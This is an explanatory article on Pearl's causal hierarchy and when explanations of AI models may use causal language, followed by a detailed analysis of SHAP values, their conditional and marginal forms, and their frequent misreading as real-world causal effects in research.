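# When explanations of AI models may say "cause": Pearl's causal hierarchy and causal language in interpretability

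## What Pearl's causal hierarchy says and why it is applied to explanations of AI models

Pearl's causal hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, called rungs. The lowest rung covers what one variable indicates about another. The middle rung covers what happens to the second variable if somebody changes the first. The top rung covers what would have happened in a past case if the first variable had been different. Researchers trying to explain AI models' outputs use the hierarchy to decide when they may say that one thing caused another.

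Suppose a bank's AI model rejects a loan application and the bank tells the customer that "low income caused the refusal". This could be a claim about the model's input and output, meaning that the model would have approved the application if the income on the form had been higher and everything else the same. Anyone who can run the model twice can check that. It could also be a claim about the model's internals, meaning that the model computes a quantity that represents low income and that the refusal depends on this quantity. Running the model twice is not enough to establish this, because the model might use the income figure only to calculate a ratio of debt to income, without representing low income itself. Finally, it could be a claim about the world outside the model. It could mean that people on low incomes fall behind on loans because their incomes are low, or that this customer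 would have got the loan with a better-paid job. A better-paid job would also increase the customer's savings, reduce their debts and perhaps change their address, and inspecting the model can't show by how much.

The reading about the model and the reading about the world can even point in opposite directions. Every input that a prediction formula uses is a cause of the prediction, as *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) points out, but an input can earn its place in the formula by being an effect of the real outcome. A bank's model might count a customer's calls to a debt adviser, which people make because they are already in trouble. Deleting the calls from the file would improve the score and leave the debts where they were. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) adds the case in which input and outcome merely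 share a cause. For this reason Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, call it crucial to keep the causal structure that a neural network induces apart from the causal structure of the things the network is about. (XAI is short for explainable AI, the research field that tries to make models' outputs understandable.)

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

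The hierarchy rests on a mathematical object, the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: a set U of background factors, whose values come from outside the model; a set V of variables that the model accounts for; one equation for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over the background factors. Each equation has the form

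v ← f(pa, u)

where pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and u for the background factors that bear on it. The arrow marks a direction. The equation says how v gets its value from the things on the right, and nobody may turn it round to say how those things get their values from v.

A game with two dice can be described by a complete model. The background factors are the values of two fair dice, U₁ and U₂. The players see only the sum, X ← U₁ + U₂, and the difference, Y ← U₁ − U₂. Each roll determines both X and Y, so the distribution over rolls determines every probability about them. The difference is zero in six of the thirty-six equally likely rolls, so P(Y = 0) = 1/6.

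An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and the distribution over the background factors unchanged. In the dice game, do(X = 2) describes an announcer who reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The report doesn't affect the difference between the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)), the probability that the difference is zero given this intervention, is still 1/6. Without the "do", P(Y = 0 | X = 2) describes learning the value of X rather than setting it. This probability is 1, because a player who hears an honest report of 2 knows that both dice came up 1 and that the difference is zero.

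### The three rungs

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three rungs with an imaginary population of patients. A quarter of them have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these resistant patients, 95 per cent have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors do not know who is resistant, but they prescribe a drug to 90 per cent of the patients with high blood pressure and 10 per cent of the rest. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and 70 per cent survive without it. Among patients without resistance, none survive with the drug and 30 per cent survive without it.

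Association, the lowest rung, concerns what an observer can learn about Y from seeing X. It is written P(y | x), the probability that Y has the value y among the cases in which X has the value x. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a shopper who buys toothpaste being more likely to buy floss. In the imaginary population, hospital records would show that 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not take it.

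A health official deciding whether to order the drug for everybody needs the second rung, intervention, which concerns what happens to Y if someone sets X to x, written P(y | do(x)). If everybody took the drug, 25 per cent of the population would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug does harm on average, but it looks good in the records because the doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to survive anyway.

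The third rung is for counterfactuals, written P(y_x | x′, y′). Here y_x means that Y takes the value y in the model where an intervention has set X to x, while x′ and y′ are what actually occurred. A counterfactual describes what Y would have been in the same case had X been different. Pearl compares this to the civil courts' test of whether the injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. Among the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2 per cent would have lived had they taken it. Among those who went without it and lived, about 11 per cent would still have lived had they taken it. So the doctors chose well, although the drug is bad for the population overall. A clinical trial cannot measure these two percentages directly, since nobody can give the drug to a patient who has already died without it.

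Each rung of the hierarchy contains the ones below it. Someone who can answer every counterfactual question can also answer every question about interventions, because an interventional question is a counterfactual one without the part about what actually happened. Questions about observations are covered too, since an observation is an experiment in which the experimenter changes nothing. Answers on a lower rung, however, generally don't settle questions on a higher one.

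### Two pairs of models

The drug example shows that the rungs can give different numbers, but not whether someone with unlimited records and enough ingenuity could always work out the answer on the next rung. Ruling that out requires two models that agree on everything at the lower rung and disagree at the higher one, and coin flips are enough to build them.

Let Z be a fair coin, and let X and Y both copy it: X ← Z and Y ← Z. When we observe X = 1, Y is also 1, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. If we instead set X to 1 ourselves, Y still copies the coin, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2. Now suppose Y copies X instead of Z. Then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1. Both models produce the same records, with all three variables equal to 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so no number of records of X, Y and Z can distinguish them.

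This kind of ambiguity grows quickly with the number of variables. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers n variables that all carry the result of one coin flip. One variable takes its value from the coin and each of the others copies a single variable, so the copying forms a tree. There are nⁿ⁻¹ such trees. They all produce the same observations, but any two differ in how they respond to interventions. Three variables give nine trees, including the two models just described, and ten variables give a billion.

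For the step from the second rung to the third, let X and U be independent fair coins, where X is visible and U is a hidden background factor. In one model Y simply equals U. In its rival Y ← X xor U, which means that Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match. There are four equally likely cases:

| U | X | Y when Y = U | Y when Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
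| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both models, each of the four combinations of values of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. If an experimenter sets X to 0 or 1, Y is still equal to 1 half the time under both models, and the same is true of X if the experimenter sets Y. Observing X and Y or experimenting on them therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

Suppose now that X = 1 and Y = 1 on some occasion, and we want to know what Y would have been had X been 0. Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background factors from what happened. If Y = U, then U must have been 1. If Y = X xor U, then 1 = 1 xor U, so U must have been 0. Action performs the intervention by replacing the coin toss that set X with X = 0. Prediction then runs the changed model with the inferred value of U. In the model where Y =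 U, the result is 1. In the xor model, it is 0 xor 0, which is 0. The two models agree on every experiment but give opposite answers to this question, each with certainty.

If X = 1 means "took the treatment" and Y = 1 means "survived", then the treatment does nothing to anyone in the model where Y = U. In the xor model, it saves every patient with U = 0 and kills every patient with U = 1. The two groups are equally large, so a trial of any size would show no effect. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use a model of nearly the same form and compute a probability of 1/2 that a person would survive with the treatment and die without it, although every experiment on the system shows no effect. For Bareinboim and colleagues, the difference matters for blame. If a treated patient dies, the first model implies that the patient would have died anyway, while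 the xor model implies that the treatment was fatal.

In this example, abduction gives the background factors a single value, but it usually leaves a probability distribution over them, so the answer is also a probability. The figure of 2 per cent for the untreated patients who died is calculated this way. Given no drug and death, the probability that the patient was resistant is about 2 per cent. In the action step we give that patient the drug, and in the prediction step we work out that the patient survives if resistant and dies otherwise.

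### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that the two pairs of coin models are typical. The theorem covers all structural causal models over a fixed, finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, in which no variable causes itself through a chain of equations. Models that agree on every counterfactual probability count as one. Each resulting class corresponds to a list of numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a finite-dimensional space, where sets of points have a volume, the Lebesgue measure. A higher rung "collapses" to a lower one at a given model if every other model with the same answers on the lower rung also has the same answers on the higher. The theorem states that the set of models at which any collapse occurs has measure zero.

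Models in which the rungs collapse can exist even though they have measure zero, just as a line on a sheet of paper contains points even though it has zero area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The two lower rungs never collapse into each other. Given any model whose variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second model in which one hidden factor produces all the variables at once. The second model produces the same observational data, but intervening on one variable no longer affects the others. The second and third rungs do collapse in some models, for instance where the relations between the variables are deterministic. This exception is of some interest for neural networks because a trained network usually computes the same output each time it gets the same input.

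Ibeling and Icard show that statistical data cannot verify that a given system is one of the exceptions. They use a topological notion of smallness instead of volume, and prove that the models where the third rung collapses to the second form a "meagre" set, which is too small in this sense for any statistical procedure to confirm that a system lies in it. This holds even if the time order of all the variables is known. By the same argument, statistical data cannot verify any assumption that would in general let someone infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones.

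The theorem leaves inference upwards possible, at the price of such assumptions. In the drug example, suppose that doctors decide on the basis of blood pressure, Z, and otherwise only on things with no bearing on survival. The quantity that would answer the official's question, the estimand, is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and under this assumption it equals

Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

This expression contains only observable frequencies. To evaluate it, we find the survival rate of drug-takers separately among patients with and without high blood pressure, then average the two rates, weighting each by its group's share of the whole population. Among the 23.75 per cent with high blood pressure, every drug-taker survives; among the rest, about 1.6 per cent of drug-takers do. The weighted average is 25 per cent, which is the correct answer to a second-rung question, obtained from first-rung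 data. This kind of argument, which shows that evidence and assumptions together allow only one value for the estimand, is called identification. The result depends heavily on the assumption. Pearl remarks of the simplest such case, where one recorded variable affects both treatment and outcome, that the data can neither refute nor support the assumptions.

Assumptions can also lead to the third rung. Wu and Wang (2026) explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that a randomised experiment shows how outcomes are distributed when everyone gets the treatment and when nobody does. It doesn't show how the two outcomes pair up within one person, which is where the coin models differ. One remedy they list is monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never harms anyone. In the coin example, survival is equally common with and without the treatment, so if the treatment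 harms nobody, it helps nobody either, and the patient who took it and survived would have survived without it. Another assumption they list is that a person's outcome with the treatment is statistically independent of the same person's outcome without it. Under that assumption, the same data give this patient a 1/2 probability of surviving without the treatment, while the xor model gives zero. The experiment can't determine which answer is right, so the choice has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works.

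### From patients to neural networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps, arranged in successive layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. To find out how the activations relate to a property of interest, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations alone. Or they carry out an ablation, in which they remove or overwrite part of the activations while the network is running and see what changes in its output.

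In Pearl's hierarchy, a probe gives evidence of association and an ablation is an intervention. The network itself fits the definition of a structural causal model. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) treats the layers and the output as the variables, the particular input as the background factors, and the network's arithmetic as the equations. The world that the network makes predictions about has a different structural causal model, and Karimi assigns questions to one model or the other. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, while a question about how much weight the network gives to some feature is about the network.

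In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, in which a language model, an AI system that answers in text, declines a harmful request. On the first rung, a researcher finds that the activations h at some layer predict whether the model will refuse (y), that is, p(y | h) ≠ p(y). This shows that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not show that the layer helps produce the refusal, since an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusal by separate routes. The earlier layer would then play the same role as coin Z in the first coin example.

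On the second rung, the researcher overwrites h with a fixed value h̃ and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h = h̃)), with the ordinary one. If the rates differ, changing these activations changes how often the model refuses the prompts in the test. Joshi and colleagues do not accept this as proof that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. On the third rung, the researcher takes one prompt that got the model to comply and asks what change to the activations would have made it refuse that time.

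They hold that a claim about a model's internals should name its estimand, the interventions it concerns, and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot exclude. They also hold that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Karimi goes further and holds that an accurate answer to any question about the data, the model or a decision is one that agrees with the true structural causal model of the system in question, and that access to that causal model is both necessary and sufficient for explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) proposes that scores ranking a model's inputs by importance be treated as hints for forming hypotheses when they rest on association alone, and that stronger explanatory claims be reserved for cases with evidence of causal structure.

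In its simplest form, the rule for causal language is that an author should write that A caused B only after stating a causal model that contains both. The model and the evidence must together imply that B changes when someone changes A, or that B would have changed in the case at hand had A been different. Proposals differ over which verbs the rule should cover and how strictly it should apply.

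## Shapley values: what moves a prediction and what moves the outcome

A bank may explain a model's decision to a loan applicant by listing the model's inputs, called features, with a number beside each, such as minus 12 points for income, minus 7 for existing debts and plus 3 for years at the same address. These numbers often come from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017 with free software. If the software computes them in the right way, they support causal claims about the model's score, but they are much weaker evidence about anything outside the model.

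### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The formula is older than machine learning. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley was looking for a fair way to divide the earnings of players who cooperate. Shapley's answer was to let the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and to pay each player the average amount by which the group's earnings rise when that player joins. If g(T) is what a group T can earn and there are n players, player i receives

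φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T) ]

The sum runs over all groups T that do not contain player i, and |T| is the number of players in T. The first bracket is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of T arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to T. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions: the payments add up to the group's total earnings; a player who never adds anything gets nothing; two players who always add the same amount get the same payment; and each player's payment for two games combined is the sum of that player's payments for each game.

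SHAP treats the features as the players. It divides the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output among them. If the average applicant scores 600 points and this one scores 584, the difference is −16 points, which might be divided among three features as −12, −7 and +3.

A team can work with a member missing, but a credit model cannot compute a score from a form with no income on it. To calculate g(T), SHAP therefore keeps the applicant's own values for the features in T and averages the model's output over possible values of the others. Conditional averaging takes those values only from cases that match the kept features. If income is the only feature kept, the missing debts come from people with the same income as the applicant. Marginal averaging takes the debts from everybody in the data, whatever they earn. Writing f for the model, x for the applicant's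 values and X for the features of a randomly chosen case, the two averages are

conditional: E[ f(X) | X_T = x_T ]

marginal: E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]

where E stands for the average. They agree if the features are statistically independent and can differ a great deal if they are not.

### The example of the irrelevant feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two with a small example. A model has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It ignores x₂ and outputs x₁, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the features are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are as follows.

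| Features kept | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where x₂ alone is kept. Conditional averaging then uses only the cases with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is always 1 too. Marginal averaging uses the x₁ values from all the cases, and half of those values are 1.

Two features can join in two orders. Under conditional averaging, x₂ raises the average from 1/2 to 1 if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4. By the same calculation, x₁ gets 1/4. Under marginal averaging, x₂ adds nothing in either order and gets 0, while x₁ adds 1/2 in both and gets 1/2. Both methods divide the same total of 1/2, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output, but conditional averaging gives half of it to x₂, which the model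 never uses.

This doesn't break Shapley's condition that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the condition applies to the game g, not the model f. Under conditional averaging, x₂ adds something to g because its value reveals the value of x₁. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows how large the effect can be in a linear model with two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model gives x₁ a weight of zero and x₂ a weight of β, and the features have correlation ρ, then conditional averaging gives x₁ a Shapley value of ρβx₁/2. With a correlation of 0.8, the unused feature gets 0.4βx₁.

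Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with marginal averages, on the simplifying assumption that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to discourage this work, because they thought SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages.

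### Why marginal averaging is an intervention

Their argument depends on distinguishing an applicant's real characteristics from the entries on the form that goes into the model. Call the applicant's real income X̃₁ and the entry X₁. Normally the entry copies the income, X₁ ← X̃₁, and likewise for the other features. The model then computes its output, Y ← f(X₁, …, Xₙ). Under the intervention do(X₁ = x₁), it is as if a clerk wrote the same income on every form. This changes nobody's income, and it does not change the other entries either, which go on copying the applicants' real characteristics. They therefore keep the joint distribution they have in the data. The same holds when the clerk fixes several entries at once, so that

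E[ Y | do(X_T = x_T) ] = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal average. In the example, do(X₂ = 1) puts a 1 in the second box of every form. The first box still contains a 1 only half the time, and the average output stays at 1/2. If we instead see a 1 in the second box of an untouched form, we know that the first box also contains a 1. The honest report and the fixed one differed in the same way in the dice game.

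This calculation needs no causal knowledge about loan applicants. Low income may lead to debt, debt may make it harder to earn, or illness may lead to both, but the entries on the form only record the facts, so overwriting one leaves the others unchanged. The only causal premise is that the model computes its output from its inputs, which is true by construction. Janzing and colleagues stress that Y is the program's output, not the real-world outcome it predicts. With that restriction, a marginal Shapley value belongs on the second rung of Pearl's hierarchy, because it is a weighted average of the effects of interventions on the form. A conditional Shapley value belongs on the first rung, because it measures what someone could infer about the output from learning a feature's value.

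A marginal Shapley value still doesn't give the effect of a particular change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misstatements from published applied papers, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. In the example, x₁ has a marginal Shapley value of 1/2, but changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value compares the input with an average case, not with a specific alternative.

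A model's predictions can also depend on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another column of random numbers. Because there was little training data, the model fitted accidental patterns. SHAP with marginal averaging correctly showed that the model's output depended on the features, while a separate test on new data correctly showed that none of them helped to predict the target.

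### The case for conditional averaging

Some people want an explanation to give credit to features the model doesn't use, as conditional averaging can. Suppose a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses postcodes, which are a close proxy for it. Marginal averaging gives ethnicity a value of zero, however strongly the scores vary with it, while conditional averaging gives it a share of the credit. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this the debate over indirect influence, and mention redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, as a case where an investigator would want to detect it. The investigator would find an association between ethnicity and the scores, which is worth knowing and can be reported without saying that the ethnicity entry caused any score.

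The shares are unstable, though, because they depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model multiplies two independent coin flips, A and B, and both are 1. The average output is 1/4 and the actual output is 1, so conditional averaging divides the difference of 3/4 equally, giving A and B 3/8 each. Now add a third feature, C, which always equals B. By the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive, A's share rises to 5/12, and B and C get 1/6 each. B loses more than half its credit even though the model's output is the same in every possible case. If B were a protected characteristic such as sex, and C a harmless-looking proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures for B because only one included C.

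Their other objection is that marginal averaging creates people who don't exist, by combining one person's income with another person's debts. If a dataset has a feature that is the product of two others, x₃ = x₁x₂, then replacing x₃ alone will almost always produce a row that violates this equation. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may not be sensible, but those outputs still affect the Shapley values.

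In the example with two equal features, marginal averaging has to run the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. A model that outputs x₁, one that outputs x₂ and one that outputs x₁x₂ give the same output on every real case. At the input (1, 1), however, their marginal Shapley values for x₁ and x₂ are (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4), respectively. These values correctly describe three different programs, but the training data did not determine which one the bank got. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against a protected group on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so that the explanation looks fair.

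Kumar and colleagues see no good option, because conditional averaging needs a model of how the features depend on each other and marginal averaging relies on unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld considers the need for such a model a fundamental flaw, but the unrealistic inputs a practical problem that better data or better models could reduce. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, holds that neither kind of averaging is better in general, because they answer different questions. That seems right, but only marginal averaging answers a question about what causes the output. Its unrealistic inputs don't make the answer false, though they do make it less interesting to someone who only wants to know how the model treats real applicants.

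### Adding a causal graph of the features

Neither kind of averaging uses information about how the features affect each other. Two proposals from 2020 add it. Christopher Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional averages but count only joining orders in which causes come before their effects. Tom Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values, which count all the orders but average the missing features over their distribution after an intervention, P(X_rest | do(X_T = x_T)). This intervention changes the applicant's actual circumstances, not just the entries on the form. If a higher income would reduce a person's debts, setting the income also changes the debts that go into the model.

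The results now depend on the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the model that outputs x₁, with two features that are always equal and the input (1, 1), the definitions give these values for x₁ and x₂:

| How the features are related in the world | Asymmetric Shapley values | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 |
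| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| a hidden factor causes both | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 |

When x₂ causes x₁, the asymmetric version adds x₂ first. Adding x₂ raises the average output from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit, although the model reads only x₁. In the causal version, the two features share the credit, because setting either one to 1 in the world makes x₁ equal to 1. When a hidden factor causes both features, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, so the causal version gives x₂ no credit.

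In the table, the first two rows of the asymmetric column average to 1/4 and 1/4, the same values that ordinary conditional averaging gives. Rozenfeld proves that this match holds for every model with two features. Conditional averaging in effect assumes that x₁ causes x₂ in one joining order and that x₂ causes x₁ in the other, then takes the mean. Rozenfeld sees this as inferring causation from correlation, and so as a reason to avoid the conditional method unless the analyst supplies a graph.

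Kumar and colleagues see a significant limitation in how sensitive asymmetric Shapley values are to the analyst's prior knowledge. Rozenfeld replies that an analyst who supplies no causal structure gets an implicit one anyway. *FADO* (2026) cites a Columbia University technical report with a theorem that supports Rozenfeld's point. It states that without causal assumptions, no method can satisfy all the report's requirements for an explanation.

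Analysts rarely know the causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn it from the data and compares several methods on simulated patients whose true causal effects are known. The true effect of a diet score on cardiovascular risk was 0.55. Kernel SHAP, the standard version with marginal averaging, gave −0.19, which has the wrong sign, and asymmetric Shapley values gave 0.03. The new method gave 0.24, less than half the true effect, though it had the smallest overall error of the methods tested.

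Even with a perfect causal graph, causal Shapley values divide up the model's output, f. They describe how a person's score would respond if their circumstances changed. The score could rise without the person becoming any more likely to repay, because the model may have learned a pattern that would no longer hold after the change.

### A subscription company and its customers

Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues show how much a feature's effect on a prediction can differ from its effect on the outcome in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation. The article describes a simulated company that wants to know which customers will renew their subscriptions. The simulation is a structural causal model written as a short computer program. To find a feature's true effect, the program intervenes on the feature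 and records how many customers renew.

They gave data on 10,000 simulated customers to XGBoost, a widely used program that predicts by combining many small decision trees. The data included eight features but left out how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into, which a real company would not know either. The three features with the largest SHAP values overall were the discount, the advertising money spent on the customer, and the number of bugs the customer had reported.

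| Feature | Direction according to SHAP | True effect on renewal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more renewals | none | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often; the company has no record of need |
| Discount | fewer renewals | slightly more renewals | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising | more renewals | none | The company advertises more to heavy users and soon after upgrades, and both go with renewal |
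| Sales calls | more renewals, but too few | more renewals | Much of the effect passes through "interactions", which is a separate feature |
| State of the economy | more renewals | more renewals | No other variable affects it |

The model is fine for forecasting. Customers who report bugs are more likely to renew, and a finance department should use that fact to estimate next year's revenue. But if a second team used the same SHAP values to decide what the company should do, it would cut discounts and buy more advertising, and both decisions would be wrong. Switching between conditional and marginal averaging wouldn't help, because SHAP already describes the model correctly. The model does predict fewer renewals when its discount input is larger.

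The result about bugs looks suspicious, since encountering a bug makes customers slightly less likely to renew. The error about advertising is more dangerous because it's plausible. Advertising has a weight of zero in the program's renewal equation, but it depends on how much the customer uses the product and how recent the last upgrade was, and both of these affect renewal. XGBoost favours simple models, and using advertising allows a simpler one because it combines information from the other two features. Usage and upgrades, which the company has measured, are confounders, meaning variables that affect both a supposed cause and its supposed effect.

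This means the error can be corrected. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning. One model predicts each customer's advertising from the possible confounders, and another predicts renewal from the same variables. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual figure and tests whether the leftovers are related. If advertising works, customers who got more of it than their usage and upgrades predict should also renew more often than predicted. The test gave a P-value of 0.85, which means that if advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85 per cent of the time. The data therefore gave no evidence that advertising affects renewal, in agreement with the simulation. The method works only if usage and upgrades don't completely determine advertising, because otherwise there would be no leftover variation to test.

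The same procedure fails for discounts. Even after adjusting for all seven other recorded features, the estimated effect is still a large reduction in renewals. Customers who need the product less get larger discounts and renew less often, and no recorded feature measures need well enough to adjust for it. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The same data could arise whether discounts discourage renewal or slightly encourage it, so, as with the first pair of coin models, the records cannot show which is true.

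The surest way to find out is to give discounts at random, so that they no longer depend on need. Partial randomness may be enough. For example, a company might email a random selection of customers to encourage them to try a new product feature, then estimate the feature's effect from the later differences between those customers and the rest. It might also introduce a change to different groups at different times, or compare customers just above and just below a cutoff such as $5,000 in monthly revenue. Each of these methods requires its own assumptions.

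Sales calls affect renewal partly by leading to other contact with the customer, which the data record as interactions. When the model includes both features, SHAP attributes much of the calls' effect to interactions. When Dillon and colleagues removed interactions and trained the model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect. So an analyst has to include the confounders of advertising and leave out the consequences of sales calls, and needs the causal graph to tell which variables are which, because the data do not show it.

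### When a predictive model gives a causal effect

The model was right about the economy because nothing else in the simulation influences it. Such independence is rare outside experiments. A more useful condition is that the model's other features form what Pearl calls a valid adjustment set for the feature of interest. Roughly, they account for everything that affects both that feature and the outcome, and include nothing that the feature affects.

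Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie explained in 2019, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, what follows for the partial dependence plot, a common chart of a model's behaviour. To draw it, an analyst sets one feature to the value x for everybody in the data, leaves their other features, Z, as they are, and plots the average prediction. If the model is accurate, its prediction for x and z is the true average outcome among people with those values, and the height of the curve at x is

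Σ_z E[ Y | X = x, Z = z ] · P(Z = z)

This is the adjustment formula that gave the correct effect of the drug in the imaginary population of patients. If Z is a valid adjustment set, the curve shows E[Y | do(X = x)], where Y is now the real outcome. The height of the curve is also the marginal average that SHAP uses when x is the only feature kept. So the same calculation always gives the effect of the input on the model's output, but it gives the effect of the feature on the real outcome only if the model is accurate and the assumption about Z is true.

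A set of features that is valid for estimating the effect of one feature is often not valid for another. Suppose an accurate model predicts survival in the drug example from two features, the drug and high blood pressure. The partial dependence plot for the drug falls from 40 per cent survival without it to 25 per cent with it, which is the drug's exact effect. The plot for blood pressure rises from about 22 per cent survival for patients without high blood pressure to about 79 per cent for those with it, because high blood pressure is a sign of natural resistance to the disease. But raising everybody's blood pressure would not make anyone resistant. It would only lead doctors to prescribe the harmful drug more often, and survival would drop from 38.5 to 26.5 per cent, so the plot gives the wrong sign for the effect of blood pressure.

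Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, look for conditions that would cover all the features at once. They change a feature in the model from 0 to 1, hold the rest fixed and average the change in the prediction. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided four conditions hold: no relevant variable is missing, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, the statistical dependences in the data match the causal graph, and the model reproduces the probabilities in the data precisely. An analyst who can rely on these conditions does not need to know how the features affect each other. But the conditions are hard to meet, and the error about advertising arose because XGBoost reproduced the probabilities only approximately. Cheng and colleagues also show that when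 relevant variables are missing, some features can look like direct causes when they are not. If a missing cause has no recorded cause or effect among the features, they advise against any causal reading.

### SHAP values in published research

Medical researchers face all these problems together. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to detect kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model discriminated well. Given one patient with the disease and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with the disease 80 per cent of the time. Smoking had the least influence on its predictions, although in the simulation smoking causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure. This is because smoking added little information once blood pressure was included.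 Insulin had the most influence but no effect on the disease. The two were associated because diabetes, which was not among the model's inputs, leads to both insulin prescriptions and kidney disease. A doctor who took the SHAP values as advice might stop prescribing insulin to diabetics.

In the simulated population, older people have more kidney disease, but in the hospital data the model associated age with lower risk. Both age and kidney disease can put people in hospital, so a young patient there is more likely to have kidney disease than an old one, who may be there for many other reasons. A common effect of two variables is called a collider. Selecting cases by a collider, or adjusting for it, creates an association between the two variables that doesn't exist in the population, or reverses one that does. Colliders are therefore an exception to the advice of Dillon and colleagues that,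 when in doubt, it is generally safer to adjust for a variable than to leave it out. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a version of Shapley values that uses a causal graph to remove associations of this kind. When they applied it to simulated and real data, some associations disappeared and others changed sign.

Researchers use SHAP to learn about the world. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) searched a database of publications in several sciences for work using explainable machine learning and found that at least 4.9 per cent of the papers used it for scientific discovery. Of the 56 papers it identified, 39 used SHAP. These figures show how common the practice is, but not how often it goes wrong, since a researcher may use SHAP to suggest a hypothesis and then test it properly.

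The most direct count of errors comes from business research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or a related method, LIME; 94 per cent used SHAP. It classified the interpretations in 42.5 per cent of the papers as problematic, and in 16.1 per cent of those in journals on three lists of leading business publications. Some of the statements it objects to are causal, such as that feature rankings give policymakers evidence for ways to improve an outcome. Others are only about association, such as that people with larger SHAP values for some feature are more likely to have the outcome. The share of papers that mistook SHAP values for causal effects is therefore probably lower than 42.5 per cent.

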